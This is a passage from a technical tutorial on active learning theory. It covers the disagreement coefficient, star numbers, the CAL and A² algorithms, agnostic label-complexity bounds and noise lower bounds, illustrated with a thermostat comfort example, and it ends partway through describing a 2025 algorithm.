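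Despite this slack, θ and n̂ always lead to the same conclusion about whether CAL achieves large savings. Wiener and colleagues show that each is at most the other times the VC dimension and logarithmic factors. So for a fixed problem with finite VC dimension, three statements are equivalent: CAL's label count grows no faster than a power of log(1/ε), θ(ε) grows no faster than such a power, and n̂ grows no faster than a power of log m. The equivalence assumes that a passive learner needs at least about 1/ε labels, as it usually does. When θ(ε) grows like 1/ε or √(1/ε), CAL therefore lacks exponential savings, and no better proof could show otherwise, though a different query rule might achieve them.

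n̂ is tighter than θ but harder to use in advance, because it depends on the labels. Wiener and colleagues regard their bound on the number of queries CAL makes as more interesting for theory than for practice. They use it mainly to sharpen bounds for particular problems, including half-spaces when the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussians, and axis-aligned boxes. θ is often easier to calculate geometrically because it depends only on distances and regions.

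### Estimating the coefficient from unlabelled data

The disagreement coefficient θ depends on the labels only through h*, so a practitioner who knew h* could estimate θ from a pool of unlabelled inputs.

The calculation rests on a simple fact that Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also use: an input lies in the region of disagreement of B(h*, r) exactly when some hypothesis in the ball labels it differently from h*. For each input x in the pool, find the hypothesis closest to h* that gives x the other label, and write down its distance, ρ(x), as the share of the pool on which the two differ. The region at radius r consists of all inputs with ρ(x) at most r. The estimate of θ is then the largest value of

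(share of inputs with ρ(x) ≤ r) / r

over all r above ε. In the thousand-day example, the third day on either side of the limit has ρ = 0.003, because a threshold that mislabels it must also mislabel the two days in between. Six days have a ρ of at most 0.003, and 0.006/0.003 is 2, as it should be.

The pool must contain many more than 1/ε inputs, or too few of them will have a ρ(x) within the smallest radii to give a reliable estimate. A pool that large is usually practical to obtain. Finding ρ(x) can be harder, because it means fitting a hypothesis that gives x the wrong label and otherwise makes as few mistakes as possible. This is trivial for thresholds, but for half-spaces in many dimensions it resembles the agnostic fitting problem, which is computationally hard.

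The deeper difficulty is that h* is what the learner is trying to find. One way around this is to put a rough estimate ĥ in its place, perhaps fitted to a few random labels. If ĥ is within η of h*, the ball of radius r around h* fits inside the ball of radius r + η around ĥ. For radii above η this gives

θ(η) around h* ≤ 2 · θ(2η) around ĥ.

A hypothesis with 5% error can therefore bound the coefficient for radii above 5%, up to a factor of two. It gives no such bound for radii near 0.1%. That would require a hypothesis with about 0.1% error, which is what the practitioner was collecting labels to find.

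A rough estimate of θ can still show that learning is likely to take many queries. Suppose the controller is learning an interval, and a hundred random days are all uncomfortable. If more than 3% of days were comfortable, the chance of this would be less than one in twenty. So w is probably below 3% and θ above 33, and the practitioner can expect a long search before the quick phase begins.

One can also drop h* from the calculation by taking the largest θ over every hypothesis in H, as Soltani Moakhar and colleagues do. Their algorithm first calculates this worst-case θ for the data set, which needs no labels, and uses it to set the size of each batch. The worst-case θ is never too low, whatever h* is, but it can be far too high. For intervals, the worst case is a range that contains a single day, so in a pool of a million days the worst-case θ is about a million. If half of the days are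 fine, the true value is 4.

A learner can also track the region of disagreement of its actual version space during the run. If the region has halved with every 50 labels so far, another 50 may well halve it again. But this rate reflects only the radii the learner has already passed, and θ may be larger at smaller radii.

With a short list of candidate reward functions, an agent could calculate θ for each one without asking a human anything. It would treat each candidate in turn as the intended one, and use its stored situations to measure how often each of the others differs from it and how far those differences overlap. A thousand candidates would give a thousand values of θ. If all of them are small, it doesn't matter that the agent doesn't know which candidate is right. If they range from 2 to 900, the number of questions depends on which candidate is right, which is what the agent needs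 the questions to find out.

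## Recognising problems where the savings vanish

The controller that learns "fine between a and b" needs the most labels when the occupant is never comfortable. CAL then requests a label for every day in its data, and no other query rule can eliminate all the possible short ranges with far fewer labels.

### One comfortable block among a hundred

Suppose the thousand days are sorted by temperature and divided into 100 blocks of ten neighbouring days. The occupant is comfortable in just one block, chosen at random, and the controller may mislabel at most nine days. The controller has 100 candidate rules, one for each block, and asking about a day tests only the block that contains it. The answer "not fine" eliminates one candidate and leaves the others equally plausible.

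As long as every answer is "not fine", the remaining blocks are equally likely. If the controller asks about k blocks, it finds the right one with probability k/100. Otherwise it has to guess, and its guess can be close enough to at most one candidate, because any two candidates differ on twenty days. Its chance of success is at most (k + 1)/100, so it needs at least 94 questions to reach 95%.

By the same argument, a learner needs about 1/ε questions when each block has probability ε. In this example a passive learner would need about 280 random days, since many of them fall in blocks it has already tried. Choosing the days reduces the number needed by a factor of about three, and this factor doesn't grow as ε shrinks. Inventing temperatures doesn't help either, because each invented temperature also tests only one block.

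### The same failure with straight lines

Half-spaces in the plane, which are bounded by a straight line, can have the same problem. If 100 points are spaced evenly around a circle, a line whose distance from the centre is 99.9% of the radius can separate any one point from the other 99. So one rule labels every point negative, and for each point another rule labels only that point positive. The learner again has to check the 100 points one at a time.

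Black, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data*, credit this argument to a 2004 paper by Dasgupta and note that it works for any distinct points on the circle. The points could all lie on a very short arc, so a learner that knew the direction of the line to within a fraction of a degree would still have to query each of them.

Wang and Dughmi illustrate the argument with points on a convex curve, which needn't be a circle. If the office's days lay on such a curve when plotted by temperature and humidity, a rule that weighs the two against each other could be as hard to learn as an interval. A learner that can invent its inputs avoids this failure, as a later section explains.

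### The star number

Hanneke and Yang measure how large this pattern can become in a given class. The *star number*, s, is the largest number of inputs x₁, …, x_s for which H contains a hypothesis h₀ and rivals h₁, …, h_s such that

hᵢ differs from h₀ on xᵢ and on none of the other listed inputs.

If there is no largest number, s is infinite. In the blocks example, h₀ is "never fine", and one day from each block gives a star of 100 inputs. Smaller blocks give larger stars, so s is infinite for intervals.

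| Hypothesis class | Star number s |
|---|---|
| Thresholds | 2 |
| Decision stumps on k features | 2k |
| Intervals that cover at least a tenth of the range | 20 to 22 |
| Intervals of any length | infinite |
| Half-spaces in two or more dimensions | infinite |

For thresholds, the two inputs nearest the limit, one on each side, form a star. The star can't include a third input, because any threshold that mislabels the third input also mislabels the one nearer the limit on the same side.

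A *decision stump* applies a threshold to one of k features. Black and colleagues show that at most two rivals in a star can use the same feature. If three did, the star would need an input that the middle threshold labels differently from both the lower and the higher one. No such input exists, because the middle and lower thresholds differ only on inputs below the middle one, while the middle and higher thresholds differ only on inputs at or above it.

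If every interval must cover at least a share w of the temperature range, the star can have about 2/w inputs. The rivals may overlap, so if each is centred on its own input, the inputs need to be only slightly more than w/2 apart.

Hanneke and Yang prove that, in the realizable case, the worst distribution requires at least min(s, 1/ε) labels and at most s·log(1/ε), up to constants, where s is the star number of the class. So for an infinite class, exponential savings are possible on every distribution exactly when s is finite.

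The lower bound comes from the same search as before. If N star inputs each have probability 1/N, where N is the smaller of s and about 1/ε, the learner has to check nearly all of them.

The upper bound follows from the earlier result that CAL asks a question at draw m with probability at most k/m. Hanneke and Yang show that the set of labels needed to determine the version space never has more than s members, so k is at most s. Adding up the probabilities over n draws gives at most about

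s + s·ln(n/s) questions.

This is 14.4 for thresholds and a thousand days, close to the 13.6 found earlier, and about 236 for s = 20 and a million inputs. Since passive learning needs about 1/ε labelled inputs, CAL can supply them with a number of label requests that grows with log(1/ε).

The same distribution also maximises the disagreement coefficient, because each rival errs on a different input and together their errors cover all the inputs. The largest possible value of θ(ε), over all distributions and true rules, is exactly the smaller of s and 1/ε. Hanneke and Yang found that several other measures from earlier work, including the compression size n̂, also equal the star number in the worst case.

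The bounds still differ by a factor of log(1/ε). Black and colleagues closed this gap for stumps in the case where the learner must label every input correctly. A separate binary search on each of k features takes about k·log₂(n) queries for n inputs. Their algorithm runs the searches together and needs on the order of k + log(n) queries, which no algorithm can improve on by more than a constant factor. For 50 features and a million inputs, ignoring constants, that is about 70 queries instead of 1,000. The algorithm also works for half-spaces if the boundary must have one of k known directions, so restricting the boundary to a short list of directions is enough to avoid the failure on the circle.

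A finite star number is a demanding condition. Hanneke (2024) proves in *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension* that no infinite class has both a finite star number and a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner when it predicts labels one at a time. Approximate differential privacy, a standard limit on how much a learner's output reveals about any single example, requires a finite Littlestone dimension. An infinite class therefore can't have both private learning and large label savings on every distribution.

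### Kind distributions and kind targets

An infinite star number means that for each ε some distribution is bad for the learner, but the actual distribution may be much better. Suppose the inputs fill the disk evenly instead of lying on the circle around it. The line that cut off one of the 100 points now cuts off less than 0.01% of the inputs, so ignoring it adds almost no error. To matter at ε = 0.01, a line must cut off at least 1% of the disk, and only eight pieces that large fit around the edge without overlapping. At ε = 0.000001, 187 fit. The number grows with the cube root of 1/ε, so the learner still has to search, but much less than on the circle.

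Inputs far outside the disk can shorten the search further. A point very far to the north lies on the positive side of nearly every line whose positive side faces north, wherever the line crosses the disk. The learner can use its label to rule out half of the directions the positive side could face, then narrow the direction down by binary search with a few more distant points.

Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, proves that such inputs are enough if the pool is unlimited and the distribution gives positive probability to every region, however remote, and zero probability to every flat boundary. The learner then needs at most on the order of d·log³(d)·log(d/(εδ)) labels in d dimensions, whatever the distribution's shape and wherever the true boundary lies. For half-spaces through the origin, only the directions of the inputs need to meet these conditions.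 If either condition on the distribution fails, some distributions again require about 1/ε labels, even with an unlimited pool.

The savings in this theorem depend on its assumption of an unlimited pool of unlabelled inputs. Sharma shows that in three or more dimensions, for any pool size fixed in advance, some distribution meets both conditions but still requires about 1/ε labels. The Gaussian distribution also meets them, but with a pool of m inputs the learner needs at least about d/(ε·log m) labels, a bound that Sharma credits to Diakonikolas and colleagues. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, this bound falls to d·log(1/ε) only when the pool holds nearly three billion inputs at ε = 0.01, or about 10⁶³ at ε = 0.001.

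A favourable target can also help. For intervals, θ was only 4 when half of all days were comfortable, although the star number is infinite. Large stars consist of rival intervals that are positive in different places, so a single positive label eliminates nearly all of them. Once the controller has found one comfortable day, the star number of the remaining intervals is 4, because it only has to find two thresholds, one on each side of that day.

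### Succeeding without knowing it

If the occupant is never comfortable, a controller that starts with the rule "never fine" has no error before it asks for any labels, but it needs about 1/ε labels to show that the rule is good. Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman, in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, argue that earlier work mostly counted the labels needed to show that a rule is good, not those needed to find it, and so wrongly concluded that many problems don't benefit from active learning.

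The *verifiable* label complexity is the number of labels the learner needs to output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule and a correct upper bound of at most ε on its error. The *true* label complexity is the number it needs to output, with the same probability, a rule whose error is at most ε, whether or not the learner can tell.

Their method for intervals has two phases:

1. Ask about random days until one of them is fine. If the labels run out first, output "never fine".
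2. From that day, run one binary search towards the colder days and one towards the warmer days, and output the smallest interval that contains all the days known to be fine.

The first phase takes 1/w questions on average if a share w of the days is fine. For a target error of 0.1%, the two searches take at most about 20 more. This gives roughly the following numbers:

| Share of days that are fine | Labels until the error is below 0.1% | Labels until the controller can guarantee it |
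|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22 | 22 |
| 10% | 30 | 30 |
| 1% | 120 | 120 |
| 0.2% | 520 | 520 |
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 |

The two columns differ only in the last row, where the guarantee takes about one question for every 0.1% of days. The row for 0.2% shows that the earlier lower bound still holds, because for any ε, some range slightly larger than ε takes about 1/ε questions to find. But if the range stays at 0.2% and the target error falls to one in a million, the controller needs only about 20 more questions, 540 in total, while a passive learner would need about a thousand times as many labels as before.

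The distinction therefore depends on fixing the true rule first and then letting ε shrink. Balcan and colleagues say that it disappears if the bound must hold for all true rules at once.

On those terms they prove that active learning almost always helps. For any class of finite VC dimension and any distribution, some active learner needs only a vanishing fraction of 1/ε labels as ε shrinks, whatever the true rule. The savings are exponential for unions of several intervals under any distribution, for decision trees with inputs spread evenly over a cube, and for half-spaces with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, even if the boundary doesn't pass through the sphere's centre. For such half-spaces, θ is at most on the order of √d/λ, where λ is the share of inputs with the rarer label.

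The proofs split a class into simpler subclasses, for example "never fine" and all non-empty ranges. The learner runs a separate search in each subclass with part of its budget, then requests labels where the resulting rules disagree and keeps the rule that does best.

This method also fails on some problems. Balcan and colleagues construct an infinite tree in which the positive inputs form a single path from the root. After finding the positive input on one level, the learner has to search for the next one among that input's children, and the number of children keeps growing. With suitable probabilities, reaching error ε takes at least on the order of √(1/ε) labels at some arbitrarily small values of ε, and other choices bring the number close to 1/ε, even though the class has a VC dimension of only 1. The tree keeps requiring long searches, unlike an interval, where the learner makes quick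 progress after the first one.

Balcan and colleagues conclude that active learning fails to help much only in "a few contrived and unrealistic problems". That is fair if the only aim is to find a good rule. Someone deciding whether to rely on the rule also needs a guarantee that its error is low, and the old lower bounds still apply to that. Testing the finished rule on random inputs doesn't avoid them, because showing with 95% confidence that the error is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 labels, even if the rule makes no mistakes.

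### Four kinds of learning curve

Balcan and colleagues left open which classes have exponential savings when the constants may depend on the true rule and the distribution. In 2024, Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues answered this in *Universal Rates for Active Learning* for learners that fix the number of unlabelled inputs in advance.

The learning curve shows the expected error after n labels. A *uniform* rate such as 1/n must hold with the same constants for every distribution and true rule, while a *universal* rate must hold for all of them but allows the constants to differ from case to case. For intervals, the best uniform rate is 1/n, because however many labels the learner requests, an interval can be short enough to stay hidden. The best universal rate is e⁻ⁿ, because the learner eventually finds any particular interval, and the error then falls exponentially.

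Every class belongs to exactly one of four groups:

| Best universal rate, active | Best universal rate, passive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrarily fast | e⁻ⁿ | Thresholds on whole numbers |
| e⁻ⁿ | 1/n | Thresholds and intervals on a line |
| Faster than 1/n, sometimes only barely | 1/n | Half-spaces in two or more dimensions |
| Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow | All possible rules |

The boundary between the second and third rows depends on a structure called a *star tree*. Its root holds one labelled input, each node on the next level holds two, and so on. Each node has one branch for every input in it, and following a branch means that input has the opposite label. For every path from the root down to a node, some hypothesis in the class must fit all the labels along it. If such a tree can go on forever, the learner can face a larger star each time it finishes searching one,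 as in the infinite tree of Balcan and colleagues.

Intervals have no infinite star tree, because once one comfortable day is found, the remaining intervals form a class with star number 4. Half-spaces in the plane do have an infinite star tree, and for them some distributions allow barely any savings, even when the true rule stays fixed and ε shrinks. Other distributions, such as points spread evenly over a sphere, still allow exponential savings.

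This classification describes how a learning curve eventually behaves, but not when that behaviour begins. If only one day in 100,000 is fine, the universal rate for intervals is still e⁻ⁿ, but the controller needs an average of about 100,000 questions before its error starts to fall.

### Warning signs during a run

We usually don't know the distribution or the true rule well enough to predict how many labels a learner will need, but we can measure its progress by counting the cases still undecided. In the earlier run on thresholds, CAL had 216 undecided days left after four questions. If it were learning an interval and the occupant were never comfortable, it would have 996 left.

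One sign of trouble is that each question eliminates few hypotheses. Dasgupta's splitting index, which Hanneke and Yang also relate to the star number, measures this by counting pairs of surviving hypotheses that differ by more than the target error. An answer eliminates a pair if it contradicts at least one of the two hypotheses, and a question is judged by the share of pairs that its less helpful answer eliminates. For thresholds, the middle question eliminates about three quarters of all pairs whichever answer comes back. But with 100 candidate blocks, the answer "not fine" eliminates only 99 of 4,950 pairs, or 2%.

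A learner that can sample surviving hypotheses can estimate this share before requesting a label, and it should do so for many possible questions. If some of them would eliminate far more pairs than the ones CAL asks, a more selective rule will help. If even the best question in the pool eliminates only 2% of pairs, the surviving hypotheses probably form something like a star, and a different rule won't save many labels.

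The other sign is a region of disagreement that hardly shrinks, so that CAL keeps asking about nearly every new input. Suppose the controller has asked about every tenth day, 100 in all, and heard "not fine" each time. A comfortable range could still lie in any of the gaps, so the region of disagreement contains 900 of the 1,000 days. But no surviving range is longer than nine days, so the rule "never fine" has an error of at most 0.9%. The current rule can therefore be good even when the region is large. When the region is a hundred times as large as the possible error, as here, further questions will reduce that error only slowly.

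Neither sign can show whether the search is about to end, because the controller can switch to binary search as soon as it finds one comfortable day. If 0.2% of days are comfortable, asking the occupant to name one comfortable temperature would save about 500 of the 520 questions.

With half-spaces, knowing one positive input may not help. Suppose the learner knows that a point high above the circle is positive, and the undecided points lie on a short arc at the top. For each point on the arc, a line can separate it from the others while keeping the known point on the positive side, so the learner still has to query the points on the arc one by one.

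## Querying when no hypothesis fits every answer

The label counts in the last two sections hold only if some hypothesis in H agrees with every answer. Otherwise CAL can discard the best hypothesis after a single contradiction, as it did when the occupant gave a wrong answer for day 428. When ν = 0.05, the best threshold has less than a 1% chance of agreeing with the answers to a hundred random questions. To tolerate contradictions, a learner has to count them for each hypothesis and remove a hypothesis only when it is clearly worse than another.

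### Counting contradictions

The number of mistakes a hypothesis makes on a small sample is an unreliable guide to its true error. For example, a threshold with a true error of 5% will typically contradict between one and nine of 100 random labels. The learner therefore calculates a lower and an upper bound on each hypothesis's true error, far enough apart that all the bounds hold at once with high probability. It removes a hypothesis only if its lower bound is above some other hypothesis's upper bound. As long as the bounds hold, the learner won't remove the best hypothesis, because no other hypothesis has a lower true error.

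In the thousand-day example, suppose the limit is again between day 500 and day 501, but one answer in twenty is wrong. Moving a threshold one day further from the limit adds 0.09 percentage points to its error, since the occupant still gives the right answer for that day 95% of the time. If the margin is five points, the true threshold's error has an upper bound of about 10%, and the controller removes thresholds with measured errors above 15%, which are those more than 111 days from the limit. About 222 days remain undecided, and a wrong answer for day 428 is now only one of many answers that contradict the true threshold.

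The way the learner picks its questions matters too. In the realizable case a contradiction is conclusive however the learner came to ask. With noise, as Balcan and colleagues point out, a hypothesis that does badly on the queried inputs may still be the best one on the distribution as a whole. They avoid this by drawing the questions at random from within the region of disagreement. If P is the probability of that region, the error of any hypothesis splits into two parts:

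error(h) = P · (error inside the region) + (1 − P) · (error outside it).

All surviving hypotheses agree outside the region, so the second part is the same for all of them and the learner doesn't need to measure it. To compare two survivors to within ε overall, the learner only needs to estimate their errors inside the region to within ε/P. With 222 undecided days and ε = 0.01, this tolerance is 4.5 percentage points instead of one. The number of labels needed falls with the square of the tolerance, so the comparison takes about a twentieth as many labels.

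### The A² algorithm

Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford built their 2006 algorithm on this split and called it A², for "agnostic active". *Activized Learning* (2011) describes it as the field's first taste of real progress on the agnostic case. It works in rounds:

1. Begin with every hypothesis in H, so that the region of disagreement covers every input on which any two hypotheses in H differ.
2. Draw unlabelled inputs at random, keep those that fall in the region, and request their labels.
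3. Calculate a lower and an upper bound on the error of each surviving hypothesis inside the region. Remove every hypothesis whose lower bound exceeds the smallest upper bound.
4. If the region has lost at least half its probability, start a new round with a fresh sample from the smaller region. If it hasn't, roughly triple the sample and repeat step 3.
5. Stop as soon as P times the gap between the smallest upper bound and the smallest lower bound is at most ε. Output the hypothesis with the smallest upper bound.

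Inside the region, the output's error is at most the smallest upper bound, and the best hypothesis's error is at least the smallest lower bound. The difference in their overall error is therefore at most the gap between these two bounds multiplied by P, and the stopping rule ensures that this product is at most ε. The algorithm gives the k-th set of bounds a failure probability of δ/(k(k+1)). These probabilities add up to δ, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

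Under a mild condition on the bounds, A² also needs at most about twice as many labels as a passive learner that relies on the same kind of bounds, apart from a small adjustment to δ. Each round halves the region, so the next round can work with half the precision and needs at most half as many labels.

Balcan and colleagues analyze two cases for thresholds. If ν is below ε/16, noise never dominates the region of disagreement, each round takes about the same number of labels, and log(1/ε) rounds are enough. If ν is above ε, the region shrinks until its probability is about ν, then stops because wrong answers can make up a large share of the answers inside it. The learner then has to compare the remaining thresholds to a precision of ε/ν, which takes on the order of (ν/ε)² labels.

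Active learning also keeps its exponential savings for half-spaces through the centre of a sphere, but only when there is much less noise. In d dimensions, ν must be below ε/(16√d), and active learning then needs about d²·log(d)·log(1/ε) labels, leaving out the δ term.

A² can finish with fewer labels than it would take to measure the error of the rule it outputs, because it compares hypotheses only where they differ. In the realizable case, the size of the region where the surviving hypotheses disagree also limits the error of each one. With noise, it limits only how often they can differ from the best hypothesis, which may itself be poor. An agent whose candidate reward functions are all wrong could use such a procedure to find the least bad of them without learning how bad it is.

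A² is impractical as it stands because it has to keep track of every surviving hypothesis, or a fine grid of them, and its bounds are very loose. The classical bound that Balcan and colleagues use would require about 89,000 labels for the five-point margin in the example above, but the example has only a thousand days to label.

### Two fits instead of a list

CAL decides whether to query a point x by fitting one hypothesis with x labelled positive and another with x labelled negative, which avoids listing its version space. Dasgupta and colleagues extended this test to the agnostic case in 2007. *Activized Learning* credits their algorithm with setting a new standard of "computational and aesthetic simplicity".

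The learner keeps two sets of labelled inputs. One holds the labels it has inferred and the other holds the labels it has requested. It also needs a fitting procedure that returns a hypothesis agreeing with every inferred label and contradicting as few requested ones as possible. For each new input x, it does the following:

1. Fit a hypothesis h₊ that must also label x positive, and a hypothesis h₋ that must also label x negative.
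2. Compare the shares of labels, inferred and requested together, that h₊ and h₋ contradict. If one share is larger than the other by more than a margin Δ, infer that x has the label given by the better hypothesis. Do the same if one of the two fits is impossible.
3. Otherwise request the label of x and add it to the requested set.

When the inputs run out, the learner fits once more, without a condition on any particular input, and outputs the result.

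With Δ = 0 and no wrong answers, this would be close to CAL. The difference is that the fitted hypothesis may contradict requested labels, since those may be wrong. The inferred labels are hard constraints, even though nobody has confirmed them. They only need to match the best hypothesis, h*, rather than what the occupant would have answered, and with high probability they all match h*.

The labels are no longer a random sample, because some come from the occupant and others from the learner. Dasgupta and colleagues handle this in their proof by using only the difference between two hypotheses' error counts. Two hypotheses that agree with every inferred label make the same mistakes on those inputs, whatever the true labels are, so this difference is exactly what it would have been if the learner had requested every label. The learner can therefore compare h₊ with h₋ as if it had n random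 labels, and the usual bounds apply. Suppose h* labels x positive and agrees with all inferred labels so far. Then h₊ does at least as well on the data as h*, and it can't fall behind h₋ by more than Δ except with small probability. The learner then either infers "positive" or requests the label, and in both cases h* still agrees with all the inferred labels.

The size of Δ is the delicate part. After n inputs, Dasgupta and colleagues set

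Δ = β² + β·(√e₊ + √e₋), with β² of order (d log n)/n,

where e₊ and e₋ are the shares of labels that h₊ and h₋ contradict. A simpler margin would shrink like 1/√n regardless of the errors. This one shrinks almost like 1/n when the errors are close to zero, and the distinction matters a great deal once we add up the questions. If the chance of a question at input n is about 1/n, the total over n inputs grows like log n. If it is about 1/√n, the total grows like √n, and the exponential savings are lost even without noise.

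The margin is still wide in its exact form. For thresholds with δ = 0.05, a limit in the middle of the range and an occupant who never misspeaks, the controller must request nearly 700 labels under the formula before it can infer its first one, while CAL needs about 14 for the whole thousand days. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* noted in 2008 that algorithms of this kind had yet to see practical use, partly because such bounds can require far more labels than necessary. It proposed asking about each input with a certain probability and weighting the answers accordingly, which is covered in the section on running the rule without listing hypotheses. The fits are also computationally hard for half-spaces, and the guarantees of Dasgupta and colleagues don't carry over to the approximations that practitioners use instead.

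The experiments used simple classes, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. For an interval covering a fifth of the range, with one label in ten flipped at random, the algorithm requested 2,141 of 10,000 labels. It requested every label at first, for a period roughly inversely proportional to the interval's length, and then concentrated on the interval's two ends. For boxes in the plane, with 1% of labels flipped, it requested 509 of 1,000.

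The number of label requests needed to learn a threshold depends on where the wrong answers fall as well as how many there are. When every label had the same chance of being wrong, the number of requests grew only logarithmically with the number of inputs. When labels became more random towards the threshold, it grew as a power of the number of inputs. The next section covers the kinds of noise under which active learning still saves many labels.

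### How noise enters the label count

Dasgupta and colleagues' label bound follows from the probability that the learner requests the next label.

Suppose it requests the label of x. Then the fitted hypothesis that contradicts h* on x must have done almost as well as its rival, so its true error is at most of order ν + β². Two hypotheses with errors that low can differ only where at least one of them is wrong, so this hypothesis is also within a distance of order ν + β² of h*. In other words, x lies in the region of disagreement of a ball around h* with that radius. By the definition of the disagreement coefficient, a fresh input lands there with probability at most of order

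θ·(ν + β²).

Only radii of at least ν + ε matter in this argument, so the supremum in the definition of θ now runs over those radii. This makes θ at most 1/(ν + ε) instead of 1/ε.

Adding up over m inputs gives about

θ·(νm + d·log² m) labels.

The second term is a noisy version of CAL's count and grows slowly. The first is new. The region of disagreement stops shrinking at a probability of about θν, so the learner goes on requesting that share of the labels for as long as the inputs keep coming. To get within ε of the best hypothesis it needs about as many inputs as a passive learner needs labels, which is dν/ε² when ν is well above ε. The total is then

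θ·d·(ν²/ε² + log²(1/ε)),

apart from smaller logarithmic factors and the δ term. If ε is about as large as ν, the fraction is about 1 and the savings are exponential for bounded θ. As ε falls below ν, the fraction takes over.

Hanneke's 2007 analysis of A² gave a bound with θ² in place of the θ in this one. For half-spaces through the centre of a sphere, θ is about √d, so the A² bound grows at least like d², while this one grows like d^(3/2). In 100 dimensions, the gap is a factor of ten. Dasgupta and colleagues suspected that the θ² came from the choice of bounds inside A², and that using the same kind of margin in A² would reduce it to θ.

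Later work refined these results. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (2021), which studies learners that may decline to classify some inputs, lists nine analyses from 2007 to 2015 that followed A². Most of the known upper bounds rely on the disagreement coefficient θ. This is hard to avoid for a rule that requests every label in the region of disagreement, because θ measures how large that region can be.

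### A slightly biased coin

Every active learner, not just these algorithms, needs a number of labels that scales with ν²/ε² on some distributions, for the same reason that it takes many tosses to notice a small bias in a coin.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 1/2 + γ or 1/2 − γ, and we want to know which. In n tosses, the bias moves the expected number of heads away from n/2 by γn. The actual number typically varies around the expected number by about √n/2. We can distinguish the bias from chance only when γn is larger than √n/2, or n is larger than 1/(4γ²). So the number of tosses needed is of order 1/γ², and halving the bias quadruples it.

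Kääriäinen used this in 2006 to show that, for any error rate ν above ε, some distribution forces every active learner to request on the order of ν²/ε² labels. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* raised the bound to dν²/ε² by hiding d − 1 coins at once. The construction starts from d inputs that H can label in every possible way:

- One input has most of the probability, and its label is always positive.
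- The other d − 1 inputs share a probability of 2(ν + 2ε) equally. The label of each is a coin toss with bias γ = ε/(ν + 2ε), and the direction of the bias is chosen at random for each input.

The best hypothesis predicts the likelier label everywhere. It errs only on the coins, with probability 1/2 − γ on each, so its overall error is exactly ν. A learner that gets the direction wrong for a quarter of the coins has an error of at least ν + ε, so it must get about three quarters of the directions right. Knowing one coin's direction reveals nothing about the others, so the learner needs on the order of 1/γ² labels for each of most of the coins, or (d − 1)·(ν + 2ε)²/ε² in total. When ν is well above ε, this is of order dν²/ε².

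For d = 10, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the nine coins share 24% of the inputs, and each gives its likelier label 58% of the time. The formula (d − 1)/γ² gives about 1,300 labels, but a direct calculation shows that fewer are enough. If the learner requests 61 labels for each coin, 549 in total, and goes with the majority, it gets at least seven of the nine directions right about 95% of the time. The published proof guarantees only about ten labels because its constant is small.

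A passive learner faces the same coins but gets a useful label only when a random input is one of them. This happens on 24% of draws, so getting 549 useful labels takes about 2,300 random ones. The active learner saves the difference by querying the common input, whose label is obvious, at most once. This accounts for a saving of order ν, and no larger saving is possible in this construction.

The table compares the growth rates for d = 10, without constants. The figures without noise assume a class that the learner can halve as efficiently as the class of thresholds.

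| Target ε | Active, no noise: d·log₂(1/ε) | Active, ν = 0.1: dν²/ε² | Passive, ν = 0.1: dν/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 43 | 40 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 66 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

At ε = 0.05, the noise hardly increases the number of labels the active learner needs. At ε = 0.001, it multiplies that number by a thousand. Exponential savings therefore end once ε is well below ν, at least on the worst distributions, and only a constant factor of about 1/ν remains. If the best threshold misjudges one day in ten, a controller needs few labels to find one that misjudges two in ten. Any learner needs many more to get within a tenth of a percentage point of the best.

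### Removing θ from the main term

After the 2008 lower bound, a gap remained between dν²/ε² and the best general upper bound, which had an extra factor of θ. This factor makes little difference for a class with a small θ, but a large θ removes the whole advantage over passive learning. θ can be as large as 1/(ν + ε), and multiplying dν²/ε² by that gives almost exactly dν/ε², the number of labels passive learning needs.

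It was therefore unclear whether every class benefits from active learning when there is noise. Hanneke answered this question at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in December 2025. For every hypothesis class of finite VC dimension, the number of labels his algorithm needs has a main term of order dν²/ε², with no factor of θ or any similar quantity. This term matches the lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

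For d = 10, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, θ can't exceed 9. The main terms, again without constants, are:

| Method | Main term | If θ = 2 | If θ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive learning | dν/ε² | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| A², 2007 analysis | θ²·dν²/ε² | 4,000 | 81,000 |
| Two constrained fits, 2007 | θ·dν²/ε² | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| Hanneke's algorithm, 2025 | dν²/ε² | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the last column the older bounds offer no real reason to choose one's questions, and the new one still promises a tenfold saving. (A bound above the passive cost doesn't mean that A² would actually use that many labels, only that the analysis can't rule it out.)

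The older rules go wrong in a harder version of the office example. The controller is learning an interval, "fine between a and b". On one day in five the temperature falls in a mild band, where the occupant says "fine" slightly less than half the time. On all other days the occupant is uncomfortable. The best hypothesis is "never fine", with an error just under 0.1.

A learner that requests labels wherever good hypotheses disagree has to request one every day here. A very short comfortable range around any given day would add almost nothing to the error, so the data can't rule that range out. The region of disagreement therefore stays at 100%, and the controller requests exactly the labels that a passive learner would.

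Most of those labels are unnecessary, as we can see by counting how many it takes to compare two rules. Over n random labels, the observed difference between their error rates fluctuates by about √(p/n), where p is the share of inputs on which the rules differ. To tell which rule is better, the learner needs enough labels to make this fluctuation smaller than the true difference.

- "Never fine" and "fine throughout the mild band" differ on 20% of days. Comparing them to within 0.01 takes about 2,000 random days. But only the 400 that fall in the band affect the comparison.
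- "Never fine" and a short range elsewhere, covering 1% of days, differ on just that 1%. Comparing them to within 0.01 takes about 100 random days.

A controller that treats the band separately needs about 400 labels inside it and 100 outside, instead of 2,000 across the whole input space. The high-variance comparisons all concern the band, which is a small part of the space, so the rest needs only light sampling even though hypotheses disagree throughout the space.

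Hanneke and colleagues describe the 2025 algorithm as adaptively isolating such regions, and their 2026 paper on passive learning uses a similar strategy. In simplified form, the isolating step in that paper goes as follows:

1. Keep the hypotheses whose errors are within a small amount of the best.
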